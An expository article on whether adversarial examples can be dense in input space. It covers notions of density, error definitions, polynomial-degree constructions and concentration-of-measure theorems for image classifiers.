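# Can adversarial examples be dense in input space? Constructions, theorems and the evidence from low-degree polynomial classifiers

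## What it would mean for adversarial examples to be dense

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to an input the classifier gets right. For example, changing the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small to see can make an image-recognition program give it a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have found this weakness in neural networks, the layered functions behind most image recognition, since they began looking for it in 2013. An early guess about the cause was that the mistakes are extremely rare in the space of all possible images and yet close to every image. This guess raises the geometric questions of how close a classifier's errors can be to every input, how much of the input space they can fill, and whether either requires a complicated function.

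### Inputs as points, classifiers as regions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072 numbers. If each number is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the image is a point in a cube with n = 3072 dimensions. A classifier gives every point in the cube one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", dividing the cube into one region per label, though a region may have many separate pieces. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this setup for its theorems, and *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also treats a neural network as dividing input space into a bounded number of labelled regions.

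The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's label changes. The error set is the set of inputs on which the classifier's label is wrong. The two differ even for a perfect classifier, which has a boundary wherever the real classes meet but an empty error set.

Defining "close" requires a distance, and two are standard. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified L-infinity by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary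 Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the choice reasonable but arbitrary, since L-infinity gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and an equal change in every pixel.

Two random points in the 3072-dimensional cube are about 22.6 apart in L2 distance. The squared difference between two random numbers in [0,1] averages 1/6, which gives a squared distance of about 3072/6 = 512. Attacks on such images are commonly limited to an L-infinity change of 8/255, or eight brightness steps per value. Changing all 3072 values by the full 8/255 gives an L2 change of 8/255 × √3072, about 1.74, which is the largest the limit allows. An attack can therefore move an image at most about a thirteenth of the distance between two random points.

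### The first findings and the conjecture

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. They found adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or networks trained on a different part of the data, so the errors are hard to attribute to the accidents of one training run.

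They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits (n = 784), an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. That is an L2 distance of roughly 0.06 × 28 = 1.7, compared with 11.4 between two random points in the same cube. Random noise did far less harm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. The tests included linear softmax classifiers, which have no hidden layers, and one of these failed at about the same distortion as the networks.

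Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why inputs that look ordinary can confuse a network that generalises well. They suggested that adversarial inputs have such low probability that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet the set of them "is dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies near virtually every test case. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but a number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one. Tanay and Griffin took the comparison literally and constructed a classifier on the real line whose errors are exactly the rationals. They also credit Szegedy and colleagues with the suggestion that the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes such scattered errors possible. Goodfellow and colleagues soon called that kind of explanation speculative and proposed that linear behaviour is enough. The result for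 linear softmax models also gives some reason to doubt that depth is the cause.

The 2013 evidence supports a narrower claim than the conjecture. Low test error means that errors are rare among inputs like the test images, and the noise experiment suggests that even a long random step away from a test image seldom lands on such an error. Both observations concern inputs near real images, and the rest of the cube could be quite different. Researchers later disagreed even about whether adversarial examples have low probability. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes one line of work that used a generative model of MNIST digits to detect adversarial examples by their low probability density, and parallel work that proposed they can also exist in regions of high density.

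### Three claims in one word

"Dense" can mean at least three things here. We can state the difference exactly with a notion from Shafahi and colleagues. The ε-expansion of the error set E, written E(ε), contains every point within distance ε of some member of E.

- E is topologically dense if E(ε) is the whole input space for every ε above zero, however small.
- E is dense at distance ε if E(ε) is all, or nearly all, of the input space for one fixed ε, such as 8/255.
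- E has a large volume share if E itself, with no expansion, fills a large fraction of the input space.

A set is topologically dense in input space if every input has points of the set arbitrarily close to it. Such a set can have zero volume. For example, the rational numbers are dense in the real line but have total length zero.

A set of errors can also be dense at a fixed distance ε while filling much less of the input space than a set that is not. For example, let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1 and let ε = 0.01. Suppose a classifier errs only on fifty intervals, each a millionth wide, centred at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. Every input then has an error within 0.01, but the errors fill only 0.005% of the input space. If another classifier errs only on the inputs from 0 to 0.6, its errors fill 60% of the space, but the 39% of inputs above 0.61 have no error within 0.01.

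The tiny intervals have a counterpart in any number of dimensions. If there is a small region of errors around each point of a grid with spacing 16/255, every image lies within 8/255 of an error in L-infinity distance, however small the regions are. The example with the large block depends much more on the line being one-dimensional. In high dimension, nearly all points lie close to any set that holds a fair share of the volume (concentration of measure), so a set with a large share of the volume tends to be dense at a modest L2 distance.

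The adversarial examples of a trained network cannot be topologically dense, in the sense that the rationals are dense in the real line. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, consider a classifier that outputs the sign of a score, where the score never changes faster than C per unit of distance. If an input has a score of size s on the correct side of zero, then it has no adversarial example closer than s/C. Networks built from the usual components have a finite C, so every input that such a network labels correctly with a nonzero score lies in a ball free of adversarial examples, although the ball may be too small to matter in practice. A cruder reason is that digital images form a finite grid on which two different images differ by at least 1/255 somewhere, so a definition that requires adversarial examples within every distance, however small, does not apply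 to them. For real classifiers, the claims worth testing are density at a stated ε and volume share.

### A changed label and a wrong label

Both of those claims are about errors, which researchers define in different ways. Write h for the classifier's label, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for a nearby one. Under the prediction-change definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ h(x), and under the error-region definition, it is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning the classifier mislabels x′. The two definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the true label is the same at x and x′ (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018, *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*), but neither condition holds in general.

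The second condition fails near a true class border. Suppose the true class on the line and the classifier's label both change at exactly 0.5. The inputs 0.499 and 0.501 then get different labels, and both are correct. At distance 0.01, 2% of all inputs still count as vulnerable under the prediction-change definition, but none do under the error-region definition, because the classifier makes no errors.

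The gap can be much wider than that. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are strings of n zeros and ones, with distance measured by the number of flipped bits, and classifiers that answer "yes" when every bit in a certain list is 1. If the true rule and the classifier check the same ten bits, the classifier never errs, so no number of flips produces an error. Yet its average robustness under prediction change is 10/2 + 2⁻¹⁰, or about five flips, even if n is a million. Prediction change can also overstate robustness. If the true rule checks five bits and the classifier checks a hundred, changing the classifier's answer takes about fifty flips on average, but six are always enough to produce an error. Switching on the true rule's five bits makes the right answer "yes", and switching off one of the other bits that the classifier checks, if necessary, makes its answer "no".

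*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region definition typically can't be measured in practice, because perturbed inputs usually come without labels. It uses a third comparison, between h(x′) and c(x), the true label of the original input, as do Shafahi and colleagues. The choice of definition makes little difference for invisible changes to photographs, because the true class does not change, but it matters a good deal for claims about the whole input space. A proof that the decision boundary passes close to nearly every input shows that small perturbations can change the classifier's label. It establishes errors near nearly every input only if there is also some reason to think that the true class boundary lies elsewhere.

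### Errors where there are no data

A classifier can have high test accuracy even if it mislabels more than half of the domain by volume. Test accuracy is the share of correct labels on inputs from the same source as the training data. Photographs occupy a minute part of the cube, and nearly all of the cube looks like coloured static. Suppose that the data occupy a thousandth of the domain, and that a classifier labels this part correctly and everything else wrongly. Its test accuracy is 100%, and its error set fills 99.9% of the domain.

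That classifier is contrived, but Petersen and Zech give an example in which two flat boundaries largely reproduce the same result. The data lie on a line segment through the origin, and the true label depends only on which side of the origin a point falls along that line. The true border is therefore the flat surface through the origin at right angles to the segment. The classifier's boundary also passes through the origin but is almost parallel to the segment, and it still separates the two halves of the data perfectly. If the angle between the two boundaries is 84 degrees, every data point lies about ten times closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, points just across the classifier's boundary are misclassified, and the classifier is wrong on about 47% of any ball around the origin. Tanay and Griffin propose a similar explanation for images, in which the data extend only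 along a thin surface within the cube, and a class boundary that continues beyond the surface can lie close alongside it. A random step in high dimension is unlikely to point straight at the boundary, which would explain why noise is harmless.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes a current version of the large-volume claim. It reports that the images a network confidently assigns to a class form a set whose dimension is orders of magnitude higher than that of the natural images in the class. This finding makes it more plausible that the set fills a large share of the cube's volume, but it does not measure that share, because a set can extend in all 3072 directions and still fill almost none of the cube.

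Another difficulty is that static has no correct label. Petersen and Zech handle this by adding a third true label to their two classes, for inputs that a person would call irrelevant or nonsensical. They count x′ as an adversarial example only if x and x′ belong to the same relevant class, so an image of pure static never qualifies. Under that convention, the share of volume that is misclassified has to be a share of the meaningful inputs, which are few. One could instead decide that any animal's name is a wrong label for static. Then every classifier that must choose among animals is wrong on nearly the whole cube, however good its decision boundaries are, and the claim becomes true but rather empty. Shafahi and colleagues consider adding a "don't know" label. The region with ordinary labels might then be too small for their guarantees of adversarial examples to hold, though an attacker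 could still push good images into "don't know". Statements about volume are easiest to justify in artificial problems, where a formula fixes the true label of every point.

### Degree as a measure of complexity

If errors near every input require "strong non-linearity", we need a way to measure how non-linear a classifier is, and for polynomial classifiers we can use the degree. A polynomial classifier computes a polynomial in the n inputs and outputs its sign, plus for one class and minus for the other. Its degree, k, is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. For example, 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 has degree 1, x₁x₂ + x₃² has degree 2, and x₁²x₂ has degree 3. Degree 1 gives a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Degree 2 gives a quadratic classifier, also called a quadratic or degree-2 polynomial threshold function, whose boundary can be a sphere,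 an ellipsoid or a saddle-shaped surface. A polynomial of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on the cube as closely as desired, including the scores of a deep network.

The degree of a polynomial classifier limits how often the label can change along a straight line through the input space. On any such line, a polynomial of degree k becomes a polynomial of degree at most k in one variable, which has at most k zeros unless it is zero along the whole line. The label therefore changes at most k times between one input and another on the line. A low-degree polynomial can still have many coefficients. With n = 3072, a linear classifier has 3073, a quadratic one about 4.7 million and a cubic one about 4.8 billion.

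On the line from 0 to 1, if the true label is the same throughout, the number of flips determines the minimum degree needed for each kind of error set. Errors on fifty tiny intervals require a hundred flips, and so a degree of at least 100. Errors on exactly the rationals would require infinitely many flips, which no polynomial can have. Errors on everything from 0 to 0.6 require only one flip, so degree 1 is enough. In one dimension, then, a classifier needs a high degree to have an error within a small distance of every point, but it can be wrong on a large share of the line with a low degree. In 3072 dimensions, the limit on flips is much less restrictive, because a boundary that crosses each straight line only once or twice can still pass close to a great many points. It can meet each point's surroundings along any of thousands of independent directions.

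## Hand-built classifiers whose errors lie close to every input

### Swapping the labels of the rational numbers

Tanay and Griffin used the rational numbers to build a classifier for the sign of a real number. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number with the opposite sign, so √2 gets plus and 1.5 gets minus. Because the rationals are dense in the real line, every input has errors arbitrarily close to it.

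A random test would almost certainly miss all of these errors. We can list the rationals between 0 and 1, for instance by denominator: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. For any small length t, we can put an interval of length t/2 around the first number on the list, one of length t/4 around the second, one of length t/8 around the third, and so on. The intervals contain every number on the list, and their lengths add up to t. Since t can be as small as we like, the rationals have total length zero, and a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1. The argument works for any set whose members can be listed, as *Hausdorff's forgotten proof that almost all numbers are normal* (2021) shows.

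The decision boundary of this classifier is the entire line, because both labels occur arbitrarily close to every number. So the boundary can fill the input space even when the errors have zero volume. On a computer, a program that applied the rule exactly would get every nonzero input wrong, because standard floating-point numbers are whole numbers multiplied or divided by powers of two, and are therefore all rational.

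### Giving the errors some width

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the comparison with the rationals lost support when later work found that adversarial examples fill regions and are not isolated points. This is a good objection to the literal version, but a small change to the classifier answers it. If the classifier errs on the whole of each interval in the list above, and not just on the rational number inside it, every error is surrounded by other errors, so a slight change to an adversarial example leaves it adversarial. The error set still contains all the rationals, so it remains topologically dense.

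Its total length can be as small as before. *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* (2023) uses intervals from a_k − t/2^(k+2) to a_k + t/2^(k+2), where a_k is the k-th rational on the list. Their lengths add up to t/2. With t = 0.002, the errors fill at most 0.1% of the inputs between 0 and 1.

The correctly labelled inputs then fill at least 99.9% of the line from 0 to 1 but contain no interval. *The Difference between Measure Zero and Empty Interior* (Leinster, 2010) describes a set of this kind that does not require a list of the rationals. The construction removes a piece from the middle of the line, then from the middle of each part that is left, and so on forever. If every removal takes a third, the length left after r rounds is (2/3)^r, which shrinks to zero, but some length survives if the removed fraction falls quickly enough. For example, removing 1/2000 of the line in the first round,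 1/4000 of each part in the second, 1/8000 in the third, and so on, leaves at least 99.9%.

A classifier that errs on the removed pieces has errors arbitrarily close to every input, because after r rounds each remaining part is shorter than 1/2^r and borders a removed piece. Stopping after seven rounds produces 127 error intervals, with an error within 1/128 of every input. However, errors this rare can be topologically dense only if they occupy infinitely many intervals.

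The same construction works in higher dimensions. The points with rational coordinates in a 3072-dimensional cube can also be listed, and a small enough ball around each one gives a dense error set with as little volume as we like.

### Why polynomials and ReLU networks cannot do this exactly

Suppose a classifier labels inputs by the sign of a polynomial p that is not identically zero. As with the networks that Petersen and Zech consider, if p(x) is nonzero, p keeps the same sign in some ball around x. If x is also not on the border between the true classes, the true label is constant in a small enough ball, so the classifier is either right throughout that ball or wrong throughout it. A correctly labelled input can therefore have errors arbitrarily close to it only if it lies on the zero set of p or on the true border.

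On a line, a nonzero polynomial of degree k has at most k zeros. In more dimensions its zero set is usually a surface with infinitely many points, but the surface still cannot come arbitrarily close to every point. *Comparing the metric and Zariski Topologies* proves this one variable at a time. Suppose a nonzero polynomial p is zero throughout some small box. If we fix every variable except the last, p becomes a polynomial in one variable with infinitely many zeros, so all its coefficients must be zero. Those coefficients are polynomials in the other variables, and they are zero throughout a lower-dimensional box, so the same argument applies to them until no variables remain. Then p is zero everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that it is nonzero. The zero set therefore contains no box. It is also closed, meaning that it contains every point it comes arbitrarily close to. A closed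 set that contains no box is nowhere dense, so every ball contains a smaller ball that misses it.

That does not yet show that the zero set has no volume. Leinster describes a closed set that contains no interval but has positive length. Mityagin (2015) proves in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* that the zero set has no volume. Near a point where p is zero but its slope is not, the zero set is a sheet with one dimension fewer than the space, and such a sheet has no volume. Where the slope is also zero, some higher derivative of p is nonzero, and the point lies on a similar sheet where a lower derivative is zero. Countably many of these sheets cover the zero set, so its volume is zero. *Theory Lebesgue_Zero_Set*, a file for the Isabelle proof checker, contains a formal proof for polynomials.

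Suppose the true border is also the zero set of a polynomial, such as a flat surface or a sphere. A polynomial classifier's error set can then be topologically dense only if the classifier is wrong everywhere off the true border and its own decision boundary, as happens when the sign of a correct classifier is reversed. If the classifier is right on any solid region, however small, that region contains a ball free of errors, so the errors are not dense. Mityagin's result covers all real-analytic functions, including the scores of networks built from smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent, so the same conclusion holds for them.

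Many image classifiers instead use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A finite network of these units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and its score is linear on each one. Unlike a polynomial, the score can be zero on a whole piece, but the rule for ties then gives that piece a single label. The label therefore changes only along finitely many flat patches, so the argument for polynomials still applies.

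The condition on the true classes is needed. If we swap the classifier and the true labels in the first example, so that Tanay and Griffin's rule gives the true labels and the classifier outputs the sign of the number, the error set is still the rationals, even though the classifier has degree 1. The shape of an error set therefore depends on the true labels as well as on the classifier, although no one expects real classes such as cats and trucks to be divided this way.

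A classifier that divides the input space into finitely many regions can still have adversarial examples within a fixed distance of its inputs. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* argues that we should expect adversarial examples that differ from the original input in only a few coordinates when the space is high-dimensional and the number of labelled regions is bounded.

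### A polynomial with a hundred narrow error windows

A polynomial can have errors within any fixed distance of every input. Take the numbers from −1 to 1, with the sign of x as the true label. Choose m evenly spaced points a₁, …, a_m and a small half-width δ, and let

p(x) = x · ((x − a₁)² − δ²) · ((x − a₂)² − δ²) · … · ((x − a_m)² − δ²).

The factor for a_j is negative only when x is within δ of a_j. If these windows do not overlap, at most one such factor is negative at any x, so p has the same sign as x outside the windows and the opposite sign inside them.

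With m = 100, the points are −0.99, −0.97, ..., 0.99, and every input is within 0.01 of one of them. If δ = 0.00001, each window is 0.00002 wide. The windows have a total width of 0.002 in an interval of length 2, so the classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs. The factor x contributes 1 to the degree and each of the 100 windows contributes 2, so the polynomial has degree 201.

The errors can be made rarer without raising the degree. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the classifier is wrong on only 0.00001% of inputs, and the degree is still 201. But halving the distance to the errors from 0.01 to 0.005 requires twice as many windows, which raises the degree to 401.

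No other polynomial could do much better on a line, because m separate windows and the true border at 0 require 2m + 1 flips of the label. Windows that touch 0 or the ends of the interval reduce this number by at most four in total.

We can also calculate how many windows, m, are needed to put an error within ε of every input. The inputs within ε of a window of width w span a length of at most w + 2ε. If errors fill a share s of the interval, the window widths add up to 2s. Covering every input requires 2s + 2εm to be at least 2, so m must be at least (1 − s)/ε. The degree must then be at least about 2(1 − s)/ε. For rare errors within 0.01 of every input, that is about 200, so the polynomial above has close to the lowest possible degree. As ε shrinks to zero, the required degree grows without limit unless the classifier is wrong nearly everywhere.

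### Stripes and pockets in image space

The same construction works for images if we apply it to a single number. If the true label of an image of 3072 numbers is the sign of a linear function, we can multiply that function by sixteen window factors in the first number alone, centred at 8/255, 24/255, ..., 248/255. The resulting polynomial has degree 33, and its errors form thin slabs that run across the whole cube. Every value between 0 and 1 is within 8/255 of one of the centres, so changing the first number by at most 8/255 can turn any correctly labelled image into an error.

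Tanay and Griffin drew the 2013 conjecture differently, as small pockets scattered densely through image space. A polynomial of the same degree can produce these too. The construction starts with the product of the sixteen squares (x_i − a_j)² for each of the 3072 numbers x_i, where the a_j are the same sixteen centres. The sum of these 3072 products, minus a tiny constant r, is negative only if every number in the image is very close to one of the centres, so it is negative in a small pocket around each point of a grid and positive elsewhere. It has degree 32, and multiplying it by the linear function that gives the true label raises the degree to 33.

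There are 16³⁰⁷² of these pockets, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹. Their centres form the grid with spacing 16/255 from the previous section, so every image lies within about 8/255 of a centre in L-infinity distance. A polynomial of fairly low degree can thus have this many separate error regions, even though it can change sign at most 33 times along any straight line.

### The checkerboard

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use a different construction to show how vulnerable a classifier with many disconnected regions can be. Each input is a list of n numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which a generative model would then turn into an image. The input space is divided into cubes of side 1 whose corners have integer coordinates. The classifier rounds each coordinate of a point down to an integer and adds the results. It colours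 the point white if the sum is even and black if it is odd, so crossing any one wall between cubes changes the colour.

A point lies within a distance η of the other colour if even one of its coordinates is within η of a whole number. To be further away, all n coordinates must avoid the edges of their cells. If a coordinate were spread evenly across its cell, it would do so with probability 1 − 2η. The bell curve is not flat within a cell, so Fawzi and colleagues use the safer limit 1 − η, which holds for any η up to 1/2. The chance that all the coordinates avoid the edges is then at most (1 − η)^n, and the share of points within η of the other colour is at least

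1 − (1 − η)^n.

For n = 100 and η = 0.01 this is 63%, although a typical point is about 10 away from the centre of the space and each cube has side 1. For n = 3072 the exceptions make up less than one point in ten trillion. Only 0.8% of points lie within 0.01 of a single flat boundary through the centre, whatever the number of dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains how concentration of measure puts most points near the boundary for classifiers in general. This also applies to a flat split, but the distance is small only relative to the size of the space.

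The sign of a polynomial can reproduce the checkerboard on a bounded box, but not on the whole space, where some lines cross infinitely many walls. For n = 100, about 99.4% of points have all their coordinates between −4 and 4. Inside that box, the product of the factors (z_i − j), taken over every coordinate z_i and every whole number j from −3 to 3, changes sign at each wall and nowhere else, so its sign gives the colour. There are seven factors for each coordinate, so the degree is 7n, or 700. No polynomial of lower degree has the same pattern in the box, because a slanted line can cross all 700 walls one at a time.

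The smallest checkerboard has two cells per side, on the box from −1 to 1. Its polynomial is z₁z₂⋯z_n, which has degree n. If inputs are spread evenly over this box, the share within η of the other colour is exactly 1 − (1 − η)^n, which gives the same 63% at degree 100 with η = 0.01. The share is this large because, although each coordinate has only one wall, at zero, a point needs to be close to the wall in only one of the 100 coordinates.

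Being near the other colour is not the same as being near an error. If the true label is the sign of z₁, this checkerboard is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. To make an accurate classifier, replace each wall with a narrow window and use the polynomial

z₁ · (z₁² − δ²) · (z₂² − δ²) · … · (z_n² − δ²).

This classifier is wrong when an odd number of coordinates are within δ of zero. With n = 100 and δ = 0.00001, that happens for about 0.1% of inputs, while at least 63% of inputs are within 0.01 of an error. It has degree 201, the same as the polynomial with a hundred windows, but applying that polynomial to z₁ alone puts an error within 0.01 of every input in the box. So in L2 distance, spreading the windows over a hundred dimensions is worse than putting them all in one. This compares only two designs, and we need general bounds to know how close a boundary of a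 given degree can come to most inputs.

### Would training produce such functions?

Tanay and Griffin accept that a classifier like the one on the rationals would have adversarial examples everywhere. They object that nothing explains why a deep network would learn such a strange rule, or how training would create the pockets. High non-linearity may make the pockets possible, but that does not show that they are likely. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) also finds it implausible that networks learn a boundary resembling the pattern of rational and irrational numbers.

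The polynomial p with a hundred windows illustrates how delicate these constructions are. Its largest value between −1 and 1 is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷, at x = 1. Adding the term 10⁻³⁴ · x, which is at most about a forty-millionth of that value on this interval, removes all the errors, because p barely crosses zero inside its windows. Training would have to fit the function very precisely to keep the errors.

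Training data would not do much to remove the windows either. Each window contains one input in 100,000, so a training set of 1000 random numbers would include about one example from all hundred windows combined. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the windows exist, and the outcome depends on which functions the training method favours.

Mislabelled training examples could create some pockets. A polynomial that reproduces a wrong label is wrong at that point and, by continuity, usually in a small region around it. But if each bad label produced only one small pocket, no training set could contain enough bad labels to put a pocket within 8/255 of every image; the grid above needs about 10³⁶⁹⁹ pockets.

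Fawzi and colleagues trained a generative model with n = 100 on photographs of house numbers and measured how far the model's input had to move before a trained network changed its label for the resulting image. For the most easily changed quarter of inputs, the distance was at most 0.6% to 0.7% of the typical input's length, depending on the network. On the unit checkerboard, the same figure would be 0.03% or less. These networks therefore look much less fragmented than the checkerboard, at least at the scale the search could detect. However, the search gives only an upper limit on the true distance and could easily miss a pocket as narrow as the polynomial's windows.

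*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* cites evidence of a different kind of error. Networks are very confident in their classifications of some images that start from random noise, which suggests that such errors occur almost everywhere away from the training data.

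## Theorems that hold for every classifier in high dimension

The constructions above are designed to put errors close to every input. But if the inputs are spread evenly enough through a high-dimensional space, any classifier that is wrong on a fixed share of them, even 1%, has an error close to nearly all the others. Several theorems from 2018 and 2019 make this precise, all using concentration of measure.

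### Why most of a sphere lies near its equator

The unit sphere in n dimensions consists of the points whose squared coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, each squared coordinate averages 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 when n = 500. The equator is the set of points with x₁ = 0, and a point's distance from it is almost exactly |x₁|. In high dimension, x₁ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so the mean distance to the equator is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.036 when n = 500. In that case, 97.5% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. On an ordinary globe, where n = 3, the same band covers only 10% of the surface.

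The choice of x₁ was arbitrary, so nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator cut out by any given hyperplane through the centre. If two points are chosen at random, the second lies near the equator perpendicular to the direction of the first. The two points are therefore almost at right angles as seen from the centre, and about √2, or 1.41, apart. A random point is roughly forty times closer to any given equator than to another random point.

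### Why a flat cut keeps errors farthest away

A cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a hyperplane. A cap has the smallest ε-expansion of all sets with the same share of the surface, for every ε. This is the isoperimetric inequality, which Shafahi and colleagues trace to Lévy and Pellegrino in 1951.

One proof uses reflections to reshape an arbitrary set on the sphere into a cap. It fixes a pole and a mirror through the sphere's centre that misses the pole, and pairs every point with its reflection. If the set contains only one point of a pair, and that point is on the far side of the mirror from the pole, the proof replaces it with its reflection. This keeps the set's area the same and cannot increase its ε-expansion. Two points on the same side of the mirror are at least as close to each other as one is to the reflection of the other, so the points' ε-neighbourhoods overlap at least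 as much as before. Repeating this with other mirrors brings the set closer to a cap around the pole.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere with n = 500. If the errors form one cap, the cap starts at height 0.104 and a random point is on average 0.10 from it. If they form two opposite caps of 0.5% each, the average distance falls to 0.08. A linear classifier can err on exactly one cap, and a quadratic one can err on exactly two opposite caps by comparing x₁² with a threshold. No error set of the same total size has a larger average distance than the single cap.

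However, the flat cut must bound the error set, and a linear classifier guarantees this only where the true label is constant. If the true border is instead a hyperplane through the centre, and the classifier's boundary is a second hyperplane through the centre tilted 1.8 degrees from it, the classifier is again wrong on 1% of the sphere. But its errors now form two thin wedges along the equator, and the average distance to them is only 0.035.

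### From an error rate to a distance

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned the isoperimetric inequality into a bound on robustness. Their inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and the true label is the sphere that the input lies on. Let E be the part of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong and μ its share of that sphere, at most one half. The average distance from a random point of the inner sphere to E is then at most of order

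Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The expression is the height at which a cap of share μ begins, and most points have a height near zero. The theorem uses the error-region definition, so x′ must really be misclassified. It also keeps x′ on the inner sphere, where the true label cannot change.

For n = 500, the limit is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, 0.14 at 0.1%, and 0.21 at one in a million. Making errors ten thousand times rarer therefore only about doubles the limit. But the bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors. For example, a boundary at radius 1.15 separates the two spheres perfectly and is 0.15 away from every input, for any n.

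The theorem guarantees an error within distance ε of nearly all inputs, but gives no bound for the rest. For example, if the errors form a cap covering 1% of the sphere, the point opposite the cap's centre is 1.49 from the nearest error, which is farther than the typical distance between two random points.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, removed the dependence on spheres. Their theorem covers any distribution of inputs with any distance, and uses only the concentration function α(ε). This is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than ε from a set that holds at least half of them. Under the error-region definition, for a classifier with error rate μ:

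- If μ > α(ε₁), more than half of all inputs lie within ε₁ of an error.
- If also γ ≥ α(ε₂), at least a share 1 − γ of all inputs lie within ε₁ + ε₂ of an error.

The proof first shows that more than half of the inputs lie within ε₁ of an error. Otherwise, at least half would be farther than ε₁ from every error. At most a share α(ε₁) of inputs can be that far from a set this large, but all the errors would be, and their share μ is larger than α(ε₁). Next, at most a share α(ε₂) of inputs lie farther than ε₂ from the majority found in the first step, so all the others lie within ε₁ + ε₂ of an error.

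The result is strongest where α falls like k₁·exp(−k₂ε²n) for constants k₁ and k₂. Spaces with this property form a normal Lévy family, and both distances are then of order 1/√n. For the sphere with n = 500 and 1% error, the constants in Shafahi and colleagues' version of the inequality put half of the inputs within 0.13 of an error and 99% within 0.26. The exact distances for a cap are 0.10 and 0.21, so those from the general inequality are about a quarter larger.

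Mahloujifar and colleagues list other spaces that have the same property after suitable scaling. These include normally distributed data, inputs spread evenly over a cube, and any inputs made of n independent parts, if distance is the number of parts changed. For 3072 independent values and an error rate of 1%, their formula for independent parts implies that changing at most 169 values is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. But the formula doesn't limit the size of each change, so the changes could appear as visible speckle in an image.

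### The cube, and why the choice of distance matters

Shafahi and colleagues start from classes instead of errors. On the sphere, suppose that a class has a density at most V times that of an even spread, and that the classifier gives the class's label to no more than half of the surface. A random member of the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

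1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here x′ is adversarial if the classifier's label for it differs from the true class of the original x, so the theorem applies to perfect classifiers too. If the two classes are the two halves of the sphere, each evenly filled, then V = 2, and with n = 500 and ε = 0.15 the guarantee is 99.5%. But if the classifier is perfect, every one of these "adversarial examples" has crossed the true class boundary and is labelled correctly.

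For the cube of images with values between 0 and 1, the corresponding guarantee in L2 distance is

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects it to π, in line with the proof.) The proof starts from the isoperimetric inequality for bell-curve data, where a flat cut is again best. Applying Φ to each coordinate turns such data into evenly spread points of the cube and never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 1/√(2π), so closeness carries over. The best shapes in the cube itself depend on the volume and on ε, so the rule that a flat cut is always best does not carry over exactly.

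The dimension n does not appear in this formula. If U = 2 and ε = 1, the guarantee is 98.6% whether n is 100 or a million. However, the typical distance between two random points grows with n, and is 22.6 for n = 3072.

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee in L-infinity distance. If a set fills half of the cube, expanding it by 8/255, the usual limit for attacks, is guaranteed to add only 3.1% of the cube's volume. This guarantee can't be improved, because the half of the cube with x₁ above 0.5 gains exactly that much. Concentration of measure therefore can't show that errors are dense at an L-infinity distance of 8/255, even for evenly spread inputs and a classifier that is wrong half the time.

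### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues looked for a more realistic model of data. As with their checkerboard, n counts the bell-curve numbers (the latent vector) that a generator turns into an image, and not the pixels. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that the image never moves more than L times as far as the latent vector. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, the share of images whose label changes within distance ε is at least

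1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ε²/(2L²)).

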